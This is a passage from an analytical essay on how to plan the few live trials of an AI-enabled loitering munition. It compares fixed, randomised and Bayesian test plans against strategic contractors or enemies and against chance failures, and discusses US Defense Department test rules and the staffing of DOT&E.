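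The five scenarios, worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, illustrate how much the wrong assumption can add to the loss. Suppose a failure is equally likely to occur in each scenario, and trials detect faults perfectly. The fixed plan, which always tests jamming and traffic, leaves an average loss of (6 + 4 + 2)/5 = 2.40. The lottery from the equalising rule leaves (4 × 3.117 + 2)/5 = 2.89. If the follower is strategic and knows the coverage probabilities, the loss is 6 under the fixed plan and 3.12 under the lottery.

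A tester who wrongly assumes a strategic follower therefore loses an extra 0.49, while one who wrongly assumes that failures occur by chance loses an extra 2.88. If q is the probability that the follower is strategic, the expected loss is 2.40 + 3.60q for the fixed plan and 2.89 + 0.22q for the lottery. The lottery is better once q exceeds about 15%.

Dividing the two trials in proportion to value is worse than the lottery in both cases, with an average loss of 3.07 if failures are equally likely everywhere and 3.73 against a strategic follower.

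The 15% threshold depends on how often failures occur in each scenario. If their frequencies are proportional to the scenarios' values, the fixed plan does especially well against chance failures, and the threshold rises to 29%. If the frequencies are inversely proportional to the values, every trial removes the same average harm. Both plans then leave an average harm of 2.63 against chance failures, so the lottery is better if a strategic follower is at all possible. With equal frequencies and a detection probability of 0.8, the threshold falls to 11%.

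To count as strategic here, an enemy must also know something about the test plan. The fixed plan protects better against an enemy that simply tries jamming, like the one that thought nobody had tested the munition. The tester should therefore base q on the chance of meeting an informed enemy, which may be much lower than the chance of meeting any enemy.

### Plans tuned to the chance of a strategic follower

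The tester can also choose a plan between the fixed plan and the full lottery. For any limit on the worst expected loss, the tester gives each scenario just enough coverage to meet the limit, then assigns the remaining coverage to the most valuable scenarios. Comparing the resulting plans across limits gives the best plan for each value of q. With equal frequencies and perfect detection, the best plans are as follows.

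| Test plan | Average loss against chance | Loss against a strategic follower | Best when q is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always jamming and traffic | 2.40 | 6 | Below 6% |
| Always jamming, then traffic two thirds of the time and the lost link one third | 2.53 | 4 | 6% to 21% |
| Always jamming, with the equalising rule for the second trial | 2.62 | 3.69 | 21% to 33% |
| Lottery from the equalising rule | 2.89 | 3.12 | Above 33% |

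At q = 15%, the plan in the second row has an expected loss of 2.75, compared with about 2.93 for the lottery and 2.94 for the fixed plan. It also always includes the jamming trial, which removes the official's main objection to the lottery.

Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, analyse the same kind of mixture for terrorism. In their model, a government divides $675 million among 47 US urban areas without knowing whether the attacker will respond to its defences. Shan and Zhuang prove that a plan based on the probability that the attacker is strategic never does worse than a plan that assumes the attacker is certainly strategic or certainly not.

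In one of their cases, a non-strategic attacker chooses New York or Chicago with equal probability. If the attacker is equally likely to be strategic or non-strategic, their figures imply an expected property loss of $32.3 million with the plan built for a non-strategic attacker and $20.9 million with the plan built for a strategic one. Tuning the plan lowers the loss only slightly further, to $20.5 million.

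The game-based plan does better in that case once the chance of a strategic attacker exceeds 27%. When Shan and Zhuang varied the budget and other assumptions, this threshold stayed below 42%, although they acknowledge that it can exceed 50% in extreme cases. They conclude that it is safer to assume a strategic attacker when the attacker's type is unknown. But in most of their main examples, even the non-strategic attacker prefers the most valuable cities, whereas low cloud is no more likely to appear where it would do the most harm.

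Their government also knows how often such an attacker would strike each city. A weapon tester would have to estimate the equivalent frequencies, perhaps with the Bayesian methods that some defence testers use, and judge q as well. A rough judgement of q may be enough. If the tester can say only that q lies between 5% and 30%, the plan in the second row of the table loses at most 0.04 more than the best plan for the true q.

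## Designed experiments in US military testing, fixed and randomised

US military testers have several methods for learning as much as possible from a few trials, most of which involve no opponent. The main one is the designed experiment, a set of trials chosen in advance to estimate the effect of each condition efficiently. It varies several conditions together so that every trial contributes to every comparison, whereas changing one condition at a time uses only some of the trials for each comparison.

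Such an experiment measures how well the weapon works, while a lottery limits the harm from faults that nobody has found. When only a few trials are possible, using range time for one purpose leaves less for the other. But some designs can include a random draw without any loss of precision.

### What US rules require

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational tests of weapons and other systems that use AI. It divides the data for an AI model into four sets. Developers train the model on the first set and tune it on the second. They share the third with the testers so that both groups measure performance in the same way. The fourth set, the independent test data, must share no items with the other three, and testers must keep it from the developers. It must represent real operations and include unfamiliar examples, and the department expects it to grow over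 time.

Withholding test images from a contractor prevents it from tuning its software to them. The contractor can still find out which conditions interest the testers. Under the Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), an early version of the test strategy goes into the request for proposals, where every bidder can read it. Testers who withhold images must also still choose which live trials to run, including whether to try the munition under jamming.

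The AI manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It would apply to a munition trained to recognise vehicles from labelled photographs, but not to flight software trained by trial and error in simulation. That software would still need realistic developmental and operational testing under the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023).

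*DoW Manuals & Publications*, a list from the renamed Department of War with entries up to July 2026, shows both manuals still in force without changes. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. It is unclear whether the update has appeared.

The rules for master plans suit designed experiments well. For each test, the plan must describe the conditions to vary, their settings and the number of trials. Where appropriate, it must also give the statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Two other documents could supply numbers for a game. A mission-based risk assessment ranks the system's vulnerabilities against realistic threats, which could help the tester set the values of scenarios. The operational mode summary estimates how often the system will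 operate in each mode. Those frequencies would help against chance failures, but an enemy need not follow them when choosing how to attack.

In its 2025 guidebook on developmental testing, which is advice rather than a directive, the Department of Defense recommends scientific test design, adversarial testing, and automated searches for outliers and for the boundaries of good performance. Adversarial testing and boundary searches are closer to the game's focus on the worst case, but looking for weaknesses is different from choosing test plans at random.

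A Senate committee has approved text that would require DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, to ensure that autonomous weapons work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. An adaptive adversary resembles the follower in the Stackelberg game, but testing against an opponent who adapts during a trial does not require choosing the trials at random.

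### The case for a designed experiment

Suppose jamming, decoys and darkness can each be on or off. That makes eight scenarios, but the tester can run only four live trials. The values below are invented.

| Jamming | Decoys | Darkness | Value | Half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | On | 10 | Odd |
| On | On | Off | 6 | Even |
| On | Off | On | 4 | Even |
| Off | On | On | 4 | Even |
| On | Off | Off | 3 | Odd |
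| Off | On | Off | 3 | Odd |
| Off | Off | On | 3 | Odd |
| Off | Off | Off | 2 | Even |

The odd half contains the scenarios with one or three conditions on, and the even half contains those with none or two. Statisticians call each half a half-fraction of the full experiment.

Suppose the munition misses its target by 2 metres in clear conditions, and that jamming adds 3 metres, decoys 2 and darkness 1. If the tester runs the odd half, the munition misses by 8 metres with all three conditions on, 5 with only jamming, 4 with only decoys and 3 with only darkness. The average miss is 6.5 metres in the two trials with jamming and 3.5 in the two without, so the tester correctly estimates that jamming adds 3 metres. Decoys and darkness do not distort the comparison, because each is on in one trial of each pair. The same four results give the effects of decoys and darkness. The tester can also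 add up the effects to predict a miss of 7 metres for jamming with decoys in daylight, which the tester never tried.

Real results vary from one trial to the next. If repeated trials of one scenario have a standard deviation of 2 metres, each estimated effect has a standard error of 2 metres, and so does the predicted miss in each of the eight scenarios. The prediction for an untried scenario is as precise as a single trial there would have been, so the tester has learned about eight scenarios from four trials. The residual-loss model does not account for this benefit of a designed experiment.

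Each half also contains every combination of settings for any two conditions. If jamming and decoys together cause a fault by day or night, the odd half includes that combination at night and the even half includes it by day. Only a fault that requires particular settings of all three conditions can be missed. Combinatorial testing, one of the methods the Department of Defense mentions for AI-enabled systems, is based on the same principle.

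The tester can calculate the precision before firing anything. At the usual 5% significance level, either half has an 85% chance of detecting an effect of 6 metres. This requires knowing the standard deviation from earlier tests, because four trials are just enough to estimate an average and three effects, leaving none to measure random variation.

The predictions also depend on the effects being additive. Suppose jamming and decoys together add 8 metres to the miss on top of their separate effects. The odd half now gives misses of 16, 5, 4 and 3 metres, from which the tester would conclude that darkness adds 5 metres. The even half gives 15, 6, 5 and 2 metres, which suggests that darkness reduces the miss by 3 metres. Darkness actually adds 1 metre. The tester cannot separate its effect from the joint effect of jamming and decoys using either half alone, but could do so with all eight trials.

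Testers using the odd half would also predict a miss of 11 metres for jamming with decoys in daylight, when the true figure is 15. Engineers would probably investigate the 16-metre miss anyway. But a fault confined to one scenario might not show up in the tests, and this is a greater concern with AI components. The Department of Defense lists unknown performance in untested scenarios among the main difficulties of testing autonomous systems.

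### Drawing one half at random

Now suppose a follower can exploit a fault in any scenario the tester leaves out. As before, a trial finds any fault in the scenario it covers, and engineers repair it. If the tester always runs the odd half, the follower can cause a loss of 6 by using jamming and decoys in daylight.

If the tester instead draws the odd half with probability p and the even half otherwise, the worst expected loss is 10(1 − p) for scenarios in the odd half and 6p for those in the even half. These are equal at p = 0.625, where the expected loss is 3.75. Randomising reduces the loss by more than a third without losing precision, because both halves estimate the three effects equally well.

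However, a fixed plan can do better than this draw. If the tester always runs the four most valuable scenarios, the largest remaining loss is 3. This plan starts with every condition on, then turns off one at a time, as an engineer might when tracing a failure.

Each effect is now estimated less precisely, from a comparison of two trials instead of four. Its standard error rises from 2 metres to 2.8, and the chance of detecting a 6-metre effect falls from 85% to 56%. For clear conditions, the standard error of the predicted miss is 5.3 metres. If all four trials failed, the tester would not know whether the munition worked even in easy conditions.

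A tester who ignores the halves and applies the equalising rule to all eight scenarios can lower the worst expected loss to 1.76. The coverage probability is then 0.82 for the scenario with everything on, 0.71 for jamming with decoys in daylight, and as low as 0.12 for clear conditions.

If the tester builds this lottery by systematic sampling in the order of the table, one of the three conditions is on in all four trials in 56% of draws, so the tester cannot estimate its effect. A different lottery, over eight plans including both halves, has the same coverage probabilities and always lets the tester estimate all three effects, though the precision still varies with the draw.

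| Test plan | Worst expected loss | Variance of estimated effects, relative to a half-fraction | Chance of omitting the trial with everything on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the odd half | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Odd half with probability 0.625, otherwise even | 3.75 | 1 | 37.5% |
| Always the four most valuable scenarios | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Lottery over eight plans | 1.76 | 1 to 4 | 18% |
| Always everything on, lottery for the other three trials | 1.85 | 1 to 4 | 0 |

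The last plan is the most attractive if limiting the loss matters more than measuring effects. Its loss is less than 0.1 higher than that of the unrestricted lottery, and it always includes the trial that an approving official would most want to see. A leaked draw would weaken it, as in the two-trial case. If the chance of a complete leak is above about 45%, the fixed plan of the four most valuable scenarios has a lower expected loss.

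Drawing at random between the two halves is the natural choice for a tester who mainly needs estimates, because anyone willing to run the odd half should have no statistical objection to running the even half.

### How much one trial reveals about another scenario

These comparisons still assume that faults in untried scenarios go unrepaired. Suppose instead that running a half-fraction gives engineers a probability r of finding and repairing a fault in each untried scenario, either because they predict it or because its cause also affects other scenarios. The worst expected loss is then 6(1 − r) for the fixed odd half and 3.75(1 − r) for the draw.

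Trials of the four most valuable scenarios would also reveal something about the rest. A fault that jamming causes by itself, for example, would appear in three of the four. If these trials revealed half of the faults in untried scenarios, the draw would beat that fixed plan once r exceeded 60%, and the fixed odd half would beat it once r exceeded 75%. If they revealed none of those faults, the thresholds would be 20% and 50%.

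The choice depends on how faults are distributed across scenarios. A designed experiment suits gradual changes, such as a miss distance that grows with jammer power, because the tester can fit a curve or add up effects. If faults are isolated, there is more reason to give each of the most dangerous scenarios its own trial. A ministry could replay known faults from earlier weapons, as *VCAO* did with faults in an operating system, to help judge which kind is more common.

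### Choosing the next trial from the results so far

Both the designed experiment and the lottery fix their rules before the first trial. In *Adaptive Test & Evaluation via Bayesian Decision Theory*, Ferry, Crookston and Ahmed (2024) instead propose updating the plan as results arrive. Their system, Dynamo, keeps a probability for each possible level of performance, revises them after every trial and compares the cost of more testing with its likely benefit. DOT&E supported the work.

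They illustrate the idea with a system that is equally likely to be good or bad. It costs $400 million to build and is worth $1 billion if good and nothing if bad, so building it without a test yields an average net gain of $100 million. A $20 million test would show whether the system is good. Half the time it would pass and yield a net $600 million, and otherwise nobody would build it. After paying for the test, the average gain is $280 million, which is $180 million more than without it.

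Whether to test depends on how likely the tester already thinks the system is to be good. At 95%, accepting it immediately and testing it first are both worth $550 million. Above 95%, the $20 million test would cost more than the mistakes it prevented. Below about 3%, it is better to reject the system without a test. A test is most valuable at 40%, where the tester would otherwise be indifferent between accepting and rejecting, and a conclusive one would be worth up to $240 million.

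Ferry and colleagues find the same pattern in a model where each trial is a hit or a miss and the tester gradually learns the hit rate. The benefit of another trial is greatest near the point where the decision would change, and cheaper trials widen the range of beliefs for which testing is worthwhile. Stopping when another trial is no longer worthwhile avoids two kinds of waste. A tester who only checks requirements may keep testing a system whose performance is already known to be very close to the threshold, and one who only wants precise estimates may keep testing after every plausible result supports the same decision.

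Dynamo also has to predict results in untried scenarios. Its prototype uses the Q-53, a radar that locates enemy guns and mortars from the flight of their shells. The tester varies the range, the angle of the shell's path, the radar's mode and the type of munition, then measures the error in the estimated firing point. A statistical model predicts the distribution of errors for any combination of these conditions.

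It separates the variability of a system's performance from the tester's uncertainty about that variability. If thousands of trials in one scenario gave errors from 5 to 80 metres, another trial would not narrow that range, because the radar is that variable. More trials can only reduce the tester's uncertainty about how variable it is. A tester of the munition who confused the two might keep paying for jamming trials in the hope of finding a "true" miss distance that does not exist.

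Ferry and colleagues acknowledge that teams can rarely choose trials during a test event, and that cancelling trials saves little once the range and crews are in place. Officials are also reluctant to put explicit numbers on their priorities. Ferry and colleagues therefore do not propose adopting the full system immediately. In 2024 Dynamo was a research prototype. Its first deployment was about to begin, and would only track and display what testers knew.

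GAO, the congressional watchdog, also called for more iterative testing in a set of 13 recommendations on test policy. The Defense Department agreed fully with seven and partly with five. By 12 August 2026 neither the department nor the services had addressed any of the 13, according to the letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren.

A Bayesian planner has no reason to randomise unless two plans tie, since it can choose the plan with the highest expected value. In the eight-scenario example, if faults were unrelated and equally likely in every scenario, it would run the four most valuable scenarios. A contractor that knew the tester's probabilities and values could make the same calculation and neglect the other four. The tester's later choices would be harder to predict if the contractor did not see earlier results, but a contractor often helps to run the trials. A tester could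 make the plan harder to predict by using the Bayesian estimates to set values and detection chances, then drawing the plan at random.

### What randomisation does in statistics

Experimenters have long randomised the order of trials so that rising wind or gradual wear on a part does not bias their estimates by affecting one condition more than another. They still test every planned scenario, whereas the tester in the Stackelberg game randomises which scenarios to test and leaves the others untested.

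The protection is nevertheless a form of minimax. Suppose a tester compares the old and new versions of the munition's software over four range days, two for each version. Bad weather will add 6 metres to the miss on two of those days, but the tester does not know which. If one version gets both bad days, the comparison is wrong by 6 metres, a squared error of 36, whereas the error is zero if each version gets one.

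| How the tester assigns the new version | Average squared error, bad weather on days 1 and 2 | Average squared error, bad weather on days 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always days 1 and 2 | 36 | 0 |
| Always days 1 and 3 | 0 | 36 |
| Any two days at random | 12 | 12 |
| One day at random from days 1 and 2, one from days 3 and 4 | 0 | 18 |

Any fixed assignment has a worst case of 36. Full randomisation limits the average to 12 whichever two days are bad. Wu (1981) proved results of this kind in *On the Robustness and Efficiency of Some Randomized Designs* for when the experimenter has no reason to distinguish one unit (here, a day) from another. Li (1983) generalised them in *Minimaxity for Randomized Designs*.

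The last row assumes that the weather changes slowly, so that days 1 and 2 are alike and giving each version one of them removes the error. If that assumption is wrong, the tester does worse than with full randomisation. Kallus (2018), in *Optimal A Priori Balance in the Design of Controlled Experiments*, showed that complete randomisation is minimax when nothing is known about how background conditions affect results, and that any case for balancing those conditions depends on assumptions about that relationship.

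Weapon testers do know something about how conditions affect results, and they could not use half-fractions otherwise. The theorems also concern errors in estimates, not the harm from an untested scenario. They support randomising as a safeguard against wrong assumptions, but they do not show that a tester should omit a dangerous scenario at random.

*A Theory of Experimenters* (Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues, 2020) considers an experimenter who wants to do well by their own beliefs but also wants a guarantee in case those beliefs are wrong. Randomising is best when the sample is large and the guarantee matters a lot. With few trials, following their beliefs can be better. Four live trials are a very small sample, so this result is a reason for caution about randomising when the main concern is an honest mistake. That reason is weaker when a contractor or an enemy can respond to the plan.

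### Writing a draw into an approved plan

Neither manual appears to provide for choosing live trials at random, but the rules may allow it. The Department of Defense requires a master plan to give the scope of each test, such as the number of trials, "or the process by which scope will be determined". The tester could list both half-fractions, state their probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375, and describe how one will be drawn. The approving office would then see every plan that could result. However, officials might not read "scope" as covering the choice of scenarios as well as the number of trials.

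The half-fractions make the draw easier to keep secret than most lotteries would. A master plan also has to list the equipment, ranges and permits that the tests need, which could reveal the draw. But each half has two trials with jamming, two with decoys and two in darkness, so the list is the same for both. Both halves also have the same statistical power. The unrestricted lottery has neither advantage, because some of its plans need jammers in three trials and others in only one.

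An outsider who sees only some of the factors in a half-fraction also learns little. Each half has one jamming trial by day and one at night, so someone who detected the jamming and noted the time could not tell which half was running without also seeing whether the decoys were out.

The contractor's staff on the range would see all three conditions. Since no scenario belongs to both halves, they would know the whole plan after the first trial. The test team should therefore make the random draw after the contractor has delivered its final software, as with software retests, and allow no changes to it until all four trials are over. Master plans must leave time for repairs between test periods, but the software can still be frozen within each period.

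Keeping the draw secret from an enemy for decades is harder. The department wants test data to be secure, but also accessible and linked so that analysts can reuse it, and every extra user is another possible source of a leak. The tester could store the results separately from the list of untested scenarios, but anyone with enough results could reconstruct the list.

The department already has a way to withhold test data. The programme manager and the test organisations jointly set up a trusted agent to help develop and maintain the data, and the test organisations work with that agent to hold it back for independent testing. The same agent could keep the result of a draw. But a programme manager usually wants the weapon to pass, so the programme office should not be able to make the draw alone.

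The office should also be unable to repeat the draw. Suppose it redraws once if the even half comes up. The odd half's probability then rises from 0.625 to 0.86, and a follower that expects this can raise the expected loss from 3.75 to 5.16. With unlimited redraws the office would always run the odd half, for a loss of 6. Banerjee and colleagues found that redrawing weakens guarantees only slowly in the experiments they studied, where researchers redraw to get similar treatment and control groups, but with only two possible plans, one redraw removes most of the benefit of randomising.

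Undeclared redraws break the guarantee, but a redraw does no harm if the tester allows for it from the start. For example, if the rules permit exactly one redraw after an even result, and each draw selects the odd half with probability 0.388, the overall probability of selecting the odd half is still 0.625.

The service's operational test agency and DOT&E could prevent these by making the draw together. The probability 0.625 is five eighths, so each could pick a number from 0 to 7 at random, seal it in an envelope and exchange envelopes before either is opened. They then add the numbers, subtracting 8 if the total is 8 or more. A result from 0 to 4 selects the odd half, and a result from 5 to 7 selects the even half. If either organisation picks its number at random, all eight results are equally likely, whatever the other does. Neither can change its number after the exchange, and they could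 repeat the draw only if both agreed.

The plan also needs a rule for cancelled trials. If bad weather stops the night trial with everything on, the team should reschedule that trial rather than draw a new one. Otherwise, a programme office that disliked a result could wait for a suitable cancellation to get another draw.

### Who would check the draw

DOT&E would be a natural second party because it is outside the services and already approves test plans for the programmes it oversees, but it has far fewer people than it did. The posts listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) total 89 authorised civilians in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The letter to the Defense Secretary has a starting figure of 126, which fits the loss of nearly 100 posts described in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). It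 is unclear why the starting figures of 89 and 126 differ.

The partial recovery was uneven. By January 2026 the space and strategic staff had fallen from 14 posts to 3 and then risen to 9, while the land and expeditionary staff, which began with 19, had 5. Congress has since required the Secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties, and GAO reported in June 2026 that DOT&E was still reviewing its workload and staffing.

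Exchanging two sealed numbers takes almost no labour, but judging whether the values, probabilities and possible plans make sense takes specialists. Some of the remaining staff told GAO that they now oversee weapons outside their expertise. The cuts also ended support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that manages the department's raw test data. CBS News obtained a letter in which the institute's president told staff that all of its work for DOT&E was ending. DOT&E's staff then had trouble accessing the data for about two months. Designed experiments need such records to estimate random variation, and Bayesian planners need them to set starting probabilities, so the loss affects every candidate method for the four trials.

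Many weapons are also outside DOT&E's oversight. In February 2026, DOT&E oversaw 15 of roughly 110 programmes in the middle tier of acquisition, a route for rapid prototyping and rapid fielding, according to the letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. When DOT&E does not oversee a programme, the official who decides whether it can proceed also approves its test plan. A loitering munition bought without DOT&E oversight would need someone else to hold the second envelope, preferably a person with no stake in whether the munition enters service.
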